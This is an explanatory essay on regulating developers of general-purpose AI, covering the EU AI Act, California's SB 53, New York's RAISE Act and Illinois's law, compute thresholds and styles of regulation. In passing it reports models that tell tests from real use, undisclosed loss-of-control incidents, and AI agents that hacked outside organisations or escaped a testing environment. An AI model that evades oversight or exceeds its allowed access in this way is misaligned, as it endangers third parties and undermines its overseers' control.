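# Regulating developers of general-purpose AI: oversight, accountability and fairness between firms

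## General-purpose AI developers and the laws that now bind them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted laws that place duties directly on the companies that train the most capable of these models. The duties vary by jurisdiction and include writing down how the company manages severe risks, reporting certain accidents to the authorities and, in Illinois from 2028, paying an independent auditor to check compliance every year.

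The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts and that companies often adapt to particular fields. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use the academic term "foundation model" and note that it matches the EU's term. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the set changes quickly. Bommasani and colleagues' examples for March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3, and all three companies released successors before the year ended.

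### From developer to user

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, images and code, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a budget that few companies have. It then refines the model with further training and tests it. Staff may already use the model inside the company at this stage, and some models are never released. To release a model, the developer can put it into its own product, such as a chatbot, or sell access over the internet, keeping the model on its own computers while customers' software sends it requests. It can also publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

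A firm that sells software for screening job applications might buy access to a model, write standing instructions for it, connect it to a database of CVs and perhaps train it a little further on past hiring decisions. An employer then buys the software and a recruiter uses it, but the applicant sees none of these steps.

Knowledge and control are split between firms in the chain. The software firm knows what the model is for, but it cannot inspect the training data or read the developer's private test results. The developer has both, but may not know that the firm uses its model to sort CVs. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can fix a fault for every customer at once, or cut off a customer who abuses the service. It can do neither for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

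### Rules for models and rules for uses

The older approach to AI regulation focuses on how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk that depend largely on a system's purpose. The EU bans social scoring, classes hiring software and credit scoring as high-risk, and regards most AI systems as posing little or no risk. In December 2024, a US House of Representatives task force also favoured use-specific rules for each sector, according to Center Forward (2026).

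There is a serious argument for regulating how AI is used rather than regulating its developers. The same model can draft a wedding speech and a fraudulent email, and the harm in the email comes from the fraud, which is already a crime. Medical and banking regulators understand hospitals and loans better than any new AI agency would. Developers cannot foresee every product built on their models, and if the law blames them for all of those products, they will weaken or withhold models that are mostly useful. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. They object that bills like those in California and New York impose costs far outside the state that outweigh the benefits within it. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture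 capital firm that invests in AI companies. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises a narrower worry, that a broad definition of "frontier model" would subject fairly benign models to needless regulation.

One reason to regulate developers as well as product makers is that a flaw in a widely used model appears in thousands of products at once, and the product makers can neither find its cause nor remove it. A model can also cause harm without being part of a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group writing to the US Senate with other organisations, complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. An unreleased model has no product maker or customer, so product rules would apply to nobody. The state laws take account of this. The Illinois General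 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers the period well before release.

Defenders of use-based rules can answer that ordinary law already covers such cases, though a lawsuit over one starts after the damage is done. In 2026, for example, plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI under California's existing computer-access statute over an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

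Rules on how AI is used can coexist with rules on its developers, as they do in Europe. Hiring rules can cover a biased CV-screening tool, while the developer is responsible for a model that could help a novice build a weapon or that breaks into computers during a test. The Commission proposed the EU Act in 2021 as a law about products and uses, and legislators added the general-purpose rules during the negotiations. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, observes that general-purpose AI does not fit the Act's product-based framework.

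### Three problems

Anyone regulating AI developers starts out knowing less than the developers do. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry about how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test before release, and what happens afterwards. In September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The public learned of this from leaked emails. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so even a developer's own checks can miss a dangerous ability.

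Because knowledge is limited, legislatures face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Unlike unhappy customers, they can't switch to another model. Economists call such a cost an externality, and it can distort a company's choices. Suppose, to use invented figures, that extra security work costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The work saves society $50 million on average, so it is worth doing. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own average saving is $5 million, and it has no financial reason to do the work. Real developers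 do bear some of the cost through lost reputation and lawsuits, though nobody can yet say with confidence how much. In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports.

Safety testing also takes time, during which a rival can release its model. Even a company that would gladly wait if everybody did therefore has a reason not to wait alone. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions whose consequences the American public bears. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, denies that innovation and safety conflict at all. The emails from OpenAI partly support Pascal's view, since executives were asking for faster testing, but they come from one company in one period.

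These problems make each other worse. Regulators who could see everything could order the security work in the example above, and they would need to see less if developers paid for all the damage. When neither condition holds, a cautious company in a competitive market has little protection against a careless one.

### Oversight, accountability and fairness

The laws aim for both oversight and accountability, which are easy to confuse. Oversight means seeing what firms do, for instance through incident reports, published documents or inspections. Accountability means making firms answer for what they do, through fines, orders or damages.

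Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. On 30 September 2026 Duball reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits and a board-level committee to review each company's controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, and President Trump called it "morally binding". If the companies keep their word, they will be overseen, but no penalty follows from what the reviewers find. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Conversely, a company may have to pay damages after an accident even if no authority was overseeing it beforehand.

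*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes how California's law tries to combine trust in companies with public verification. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

Fairness between firms can mean three things, and people who call a law unfair may have any of them in mind. First, a company's duties should match the risk its models pose and its capacity to comply. Legislatures pursue this mostly with numerical thresholds for model size or company revenue. Second, developers with similar models should face similar duties, wherever they are based and however they release the models. Third, rules should not be written to suit the companies that already lead the market.

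These senses of fairness can conflict. An exemption for small developers spares them paperwork, but it may leave two rivals with equally capable models under different duties. Requiring the same paperwork from every developer is equal treatment in one sense, but a start-up may struggle with a load that a company with a large legal department hardly notices.

A recent example of the worry about incumbents is the blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then displace the states' own rules, which lawyers call preemption. OpenAI took the substance from bills that state legislators had written, which weakens the simplest charge of self-dealing. But a company that already has to follow those laws loses little when they become the national rule, and it gains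 protection from stricter state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories instead asked the Senate for standards that the government sets and that states are free to add to.

Keeping the companies out of rule-making altogether would be hard, because they employ so many of the people who understand the technology. For example, among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California emergency agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

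### From promises to binding law

The first commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

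In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, and it would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, says he found the bill too broad and poorly matched to risk. Newsom had objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where they were used, which is a version of the argument for regulating uses of AI.

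Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The final version, dated June 2025, did not endorse any bill. It recommended more public information from developers, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events. Weeks later Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, along similar lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a wider shift in that year's state bills from liability for harm towards transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

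New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be amended. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also finds the scope of the two laws largely identical. Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its annual independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws.

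Lawyers disagree about how the three states' laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an addition to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer on the core duties, since a developer can prepare largely the same framework for all three states, with the audit as the main exception.

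*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the state laws' shared reliance on mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But this approach leaves developers to decide much of what safety requires, because each developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. The EU Act itself sets more requirements, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one accepted way to comply.

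| Law | Enforcer | Start date | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment, security and incident reporting for those with systemic risk, the Act's term for potential large-scale harm |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
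| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports on a shorter deadline than California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general, with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties close to California's, plus an annual independent audit |

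## Who is covered by the rules

Thousands of firms train or adapt AI models, but the EU and state laws place their heaviest duties on a handful of them. Legislatures select these firms with thresholds, which impose a duty on any firm that exceeds a fixed value on some measure. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible measures into four groups: properties of the company, such as headcount or revenue; the money or computation used to build the model; what the model can do in tests; and how widely people use it.

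A law about dangerous abilities would ideally measure them directly, but developers can't test a model until it exists, and experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust. User numbers become available even later, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn them. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to budget for the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that governments settled on compute because they often learn what a model can do only after its training or release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

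### Calculating training compute

For a large language model, a common approximation is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

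A hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, requires 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, of training compute. The developer can check this figure against its hardware. If it uses 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 10^19 per second and would need about 83 days. The Commission accepts estimates based on either the model's design or the hardware, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

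### The European tests

The EU has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, sets the lower one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* equates this amount of compute with about a billion parameters and a large dataset, and the formula gives roughly 10^23 for a billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The threshold is only indicative, because the rules can exclude a model above it that lacks generality and cover one below it that handles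 a wide range of tasks well.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is legally presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025).

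In the notice, the developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it must show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that postpones its risk assessment until the Commission answers risks breaching them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The Act lists other evidence the Commission may consider, including test results, the size of the dataset and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

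These rules apply to any general-purpose model placed on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the paperwork, but if the model has systemic risk, all the duties still apply.

### The American tests

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's upper one. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It must then meet the lighter duties, which include publishing a short report with each new model, reporting incidents, and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

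The heavier duties, most importantly publishing a safety framework, fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million and let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation. Legislators dropped both provisions to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The threshold therefore leaves no room for officials to designate a model below it or for a developer above it to argue for an exemption.

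Illinois and, since its March 2026 amendment, New York follow the same design, with the first step set at 10^26 operations and the second at $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share the core of these laws.

The invented model shows how far apart the European and American lines are.

| Test | Threshold | Model with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
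|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, images or video | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Not covered |
| California, large frontier developer | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Not covered, whatever the revenue |

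The developer could still reach California's threshold without building a new model, by adding 2.8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, about 39 per cent of the computation used in the original run.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further on their own data. If each of them became a provider, the EU's rules for developers would bind companies that have never built a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after such a change. In its guidelines, the Commission tried to fill this gap by treating a firm as the provider of a new model only if the firm significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

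Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes the invented model on a billion tokens of clinical notes. By the same formula, this takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one thirty-thousandth of the original run. The company would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to reach one third of the original run (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP), and hardly any customer will come near that.

The company may not know the original figure, though, since developers often keep it secret. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines allow for this. The limit then becomes one third of the relevant legal threshold, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. For the medical company, the limit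 would drop to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens, which is a seventh of the limit for a firm that knows the true figure.

The new provider's duties depend on the model it started from. Usually it has to document only its own changes and the data used to make them. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. These rules don't apply to the original developer, because its further training remains part of the same model however much compute it uses.

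The rule spares ordinary customers, but compute is the wrong measure if the concern is safety. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with weapons or hacking, using far less than one third of the original compute. The wider test of significant change might still cover a firm that does this, since Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment as case by case. But the European Commission has since told companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies using the one-third figure.

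California has no one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside the law.

### How well compute tracks risk

Compute has advantages as a measure for deciding which developers the rules cover. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing.

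Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, while the largest training runs keep growing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in 20 months, and California's threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. Belfield puts the training compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which was over the EU threshold well before the Act became law. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering models far behind the frontier while missing small, efficient models with abilities that once required much larger ones.

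Raising the threshold corrects only the first of these errors. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The hypothetical model would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the model itself would be unchanged. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one, makes computation harder to count. Suppose the invented model writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 20 billion parameters. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes the larger model about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. PPC Land reports that the Commission counts computation spent on generating synthetic data, so the total is about 1.8 ×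 10^24 FLOP, almost eight times the computation for training the student alone but less than a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold. SB 53 refers to the original training run and later modifications, and doesn't mention generating data.

The EU guidelines partly address this problem by continuing to cover smaller variants of a covered model when the same company makes them. A rival's student model, trained on text obtained from the covered model, is harder to regulate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation in a project, including abandoned branches, since narrower rules let developers leave out large parts of their work. It would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety research never pushes a model over a regulatory threshold. But it would also exempt the compute behind existing open resources, which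 would benefit a student model trained on freely published outputs.

Training compute also excludes the computation used when people run the model. The same model can answer at once or work on a problem for hours. Letting it generate a hundred times as many tokens on a task may make it much more capable at that task, but doesn't increase the training compute counted under the statute. Bommasani and colleagues already saw developers moving computation from training to use in 2025.

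All the official compute figures come from the developers. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but they don't exist for a developer that owns its data centres. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95 per cent accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on a customer who disguises the work. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York law on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope. Many concluded that they weren't, or at least acted as if they weren't.

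Outsiders disagree about how many models cross the thresholds. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* put the number that met SB 53's thresholds at three. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law would cover five to eight companies, but said that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Both model counts are surely too low by now. If training compute had kept doubling every six months since GPT-4, the largest runs of late 2026 would be above 10^27 FLOP, and even models a year or more behind the leaders would be over California's threshold. This extrapolation may overstate the growth, but half as many doublings would still put the leaders well past 10^26.

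Brookings also relays a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies keep their compute just below 10^26 or arrange their affairs to stay under $500 million. For the market leaders, the compute concern seems weaker than the $500 million one, because they would be giving up several years of growth to avoid paperwork. It is more plausible for a company already near the compute threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. The EU's approach is similar, since its compute threshold creates a presumption that developers or regulators can overturn. This leaves developers uncertain and makes a good deal of work for the AI Office, which has to find dangerous small models before it can designate them. California's threshold is easier to apply but can't cover a model below it that proves unexpectedly dangerous. The legislature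 acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that the law single out companies by the scale of their AI activity, for instance by their yearly spending on AI research and development, and regulate those companies' conduct. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi and co-authors.

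Much of what the laws demand already concerns the company as a whole, such as protecting model weights from theft, listening to worried staff and deciding who may use an unreleased model. These practices don't begin when one training run passes 10^26 operations. A company-wide trigger would also avoid most of the arguments above about distillation, synthetic data and computation at the time of use. A large developer couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among several models that each stay below the threshold. Auditors already examine companies' spending, although they would need a definition of AI research to separate spending on it from the rest.

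Bommasani and colleagues object to the usual measures of company size, such as headcount and total revenue. A small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model, and they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof. A huge retailer or bank, on the other hand, would be covered even if it were only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the retailer or bank, but it would still miss a company like DeepSeek that achieves a lot with little money. Supporters of the company approach could add a second trigger for unusually capable models from small developers, but they would then need the model tests they hoped to avoid.

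SB 53 is a compromise that combines company and model thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment explains this as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller firms. But the heavier duties apply only to companies that pass both tests. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no revenue yet, needn't publish a safety framework. A law that applied to companies passing either test would cover that laboratory, along with many firms that pose little danger. Ziosi and co-authors list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

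### Models that nobody outside the company can use

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public report on a model is due only when the company makes the model available to a third party. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to send internal-use summaries, but they must report critical safety incidents with unreleased models.

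The EU Act is much less clear, and the incidents of 2026 led to a dispute over what it covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that existed only inside the company.

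The case against covering models used only internally is that the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The law firm Weil therefore says in its guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, that the Act generally doesn't apply to such models unless they are essential for providing a product or service or affect people's rights. The European Commission also treats these two kinds of internal use as placing a model on the market.

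Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that the Act doesn't cover AI systems they use only internally. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and uncontrolled behaviour in AI, concedes that internal models are "not obviously" covered but identifies four readings of the Act under which they could be. One relies on the term "putting into service", which can include a company making a system available for its own use in the EU. On this reading, the research exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when staff start to rely on the system for real work, because it covers only activity before deployment, whether internal or external.

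The exceptions for internal use could matter more than either side's general position. If an unreleased model writes the code or training data for a commercial one, the Commission could argue that the unreleased model is essential to a product. OpenAI or Anthropic could reply that a product may benefit from a research model without depending on it. If an intrusion exposed the personal data of people in the EU, the Commission could say that the model affected their rights. The companies would probably answer that the exception concerns what a model is used for, and that nobody intentionally used this model to break into anything.

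A further argument is that the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale in Europe may be covered through the released version. This argument wouldn't apply to a model trained from scratch and never sold. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter, most likely after one of the companies challenges a decision against it.

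## How requirements are written and kept up to date

A legislature that has decided which developers to cover must also decide how precise to make their obligations. It can write a precise rule, whose content is fixed in advance. For example, the EU gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, and it is easy to check whether they met the deadline. It can also write a broad standard, which gets its content when a regulator or court applies it to a particular company. The EU does this when it requires developers to protect such models with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and competent engineers could disagree about whether a company has done so.

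### The cost of precision

Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use. Whoever writes a rule has to research what it should require before anyone acts. Under a standard, each company pays lawyers and engineers to predict what a court would expect, and the court may later have to investigate the same question. A rule is therefore a better investment when many people will apply it often, as drivers do with a speed limit.

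Suppose, to use invented figures, that researching a precise rule on model security costs the state €3 million more than writing "reasonable care" into the law, and that each later decision under the rule saves €100,000 in expert advice. The savings cover the extra cost after 30 decisions. Ten developers that each face two such decisions a year would reach that number in 18 months. But if new kinds of attack make the rule obsolete after a year, it has saved only €2 million and the state has to start the research again.

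By this reasoning, frontier AI seems to suit broad standards, because the laws cover few companies and the technology changes fast. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties.

But the calculation leaves out the harm. Kaplow also observes that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A court may not explain what "reasonable care" meant until after someone has stolen the model, when a judgment can't get it back. Developers also know their own costs better than a regulator does, and can exaggerate them when arguing with the regulator over what is reasonable.

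The choice between precise rules and broad standards affects what staff a regulator needs. A precise rule takes expertise to write, but an inspector with a checklist can often enforce it. Enforcing a broad standard requires people who can argue with a developer's best engineers in every case. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to pay technical specialists well above normal government salaries.

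### Methods, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, often, follow that plan. Kaplow's distinction applies within each type. For example, a required result can be an exact number or a vague aim.

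Which type of requirement works best depends largely on what the government can find out. If companies in an industry work in similar ways and continue to do so, officials can identify a good method and require every company to use it. If officials can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, they can set a limit and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. Where methods vary too much and the harm is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation.

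American meat inspection is an example of regulation that requires firms to write their own safety plans. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Under rules from 1996, each plant has to chart its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and record whether it stays within the limits. The Department of Agriculture doesn't approve the plans in advance, but it can read the records, take its own samples and act against a plant with an inadequate plan.

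Frontier developers resemble one another at any given time, but their methods change quickly, and nobody can directly measure the probability of a rare catastrophe. By Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, these conditions favour management-based regulation, which the EU and the US states have largely chosen. But their argument assumes that companies can work out how to control the risk more easily than the government can. A meat plant can look up the temperature that kills salmonella, but nobody has a comparable figure for stopping a model from evading human oversight, so a developer can write a complete plan and follow it exactly without making the model safe.

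A plan also does little good if the company can ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a decision in two stages. The company first decides whether to plan, given the cost of planning and the expected penalty for not doing so. Once it has a plan, it learns the net value to itself of carrying the plan out, M, which is negative if the work costs more than the company gains. If P is the expected penalty for leaving the plan on the shelf, the company carries it out only when

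M > −P

If a company's plan calls for security work that would cost it a net $20 million, the expected penalty for skipping the work has to exceed $20 million. If the regulator catches only one in four companies that skip the work, the fine has to exceed $80 million. A Massachusetts law requires companies to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but it doesn't require them to carry the plans out. A strict duty to follow the plan gives a company less reason to look for problems, because it must fix every one it finds. The regulator therefore has to judge the quality of the plan as well as check that the company follows it.

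### One duty in four forms

The table gives four ways to write a duty to prevent model theft, with technical details from the EU's Code of Practice. Theft is a useful test case because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards.

| Form | Possible wording | What an enforcer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | Encrypt every stored copy of the parameters with at least 256-bit security, and review access rights every six months. | A copy was unencrypted, or a review was late. |
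| Broad standard | Take reasonable care to prevent theft of the model. | What a careful developer would have done at the time, and that this one did less. |
| Performance-based duty | Keep the model safe from ten experienced hackers from outside the company who spend several months and up to €1 million. | Attackers of that strength succeeded, or could have. |
| Management-based duty | Decide which attackers to defend against, write a plan to stop them, carry it out and review it yearly. | The plan was missing or incomplete, or the company didn't follow it. |

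A criminal group might bribe an engineer to steal a copy of the parameters, which she decrypts as part of her job. If the company had encrypted its stored copies and reviewed access on time, it would have complied with the precise rule. Under the broad standard, a court could ask whether a careful company would have let one person copy the whole model unsupervised. The enforcer might well win, but only after a long argument between expert witnesses.

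The performance-based duty would miss this theft because it covers only outsiders, and the engineer already had access. Its drafters could add insiders, but enforcing it before a theft would still be hard. The regulator would have to hire people to attack the company, and if they failed, the regulator would learn only that those attackers weren't good enough. Under the management-based duty, the regulator would have an easy case if the company's plan promised to vet staff and the company never did. If the plan didn't mention insiders and the law didn't require it to, there would probably be no case.

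The Code of Practice combines these forms. Each developer sets a security goal and names the attackers it defends against, who must include insiders and outside groups like the one in the table. It must also put in place a long list of measures, from background checks to encryption. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. This is a sensible way to keep requirements precise while allowing better methods, though the AI Office has to be able to tell whether a substitute works as well as the listed measure.

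The Code is much less specific about making a model behave safely than about computer security. It lists filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages, but only as examples. The difference fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory, since computer security is an older field with methods that work in many companies, and AI safety has few such methods.

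### Where to put the detail

Legislators can leave some of the detail of the requirements to officials, outside experts, standards bodies or the companies themselves.

| Layer | Speed of change | Democratic control | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Usually years, sometimes months | Elected legislators vote on the text | Directly binding |
| Agency rule | Months to years | Officials write it under powers that legislators grant and can withdraw | Directly binding, subject to challenge in court |
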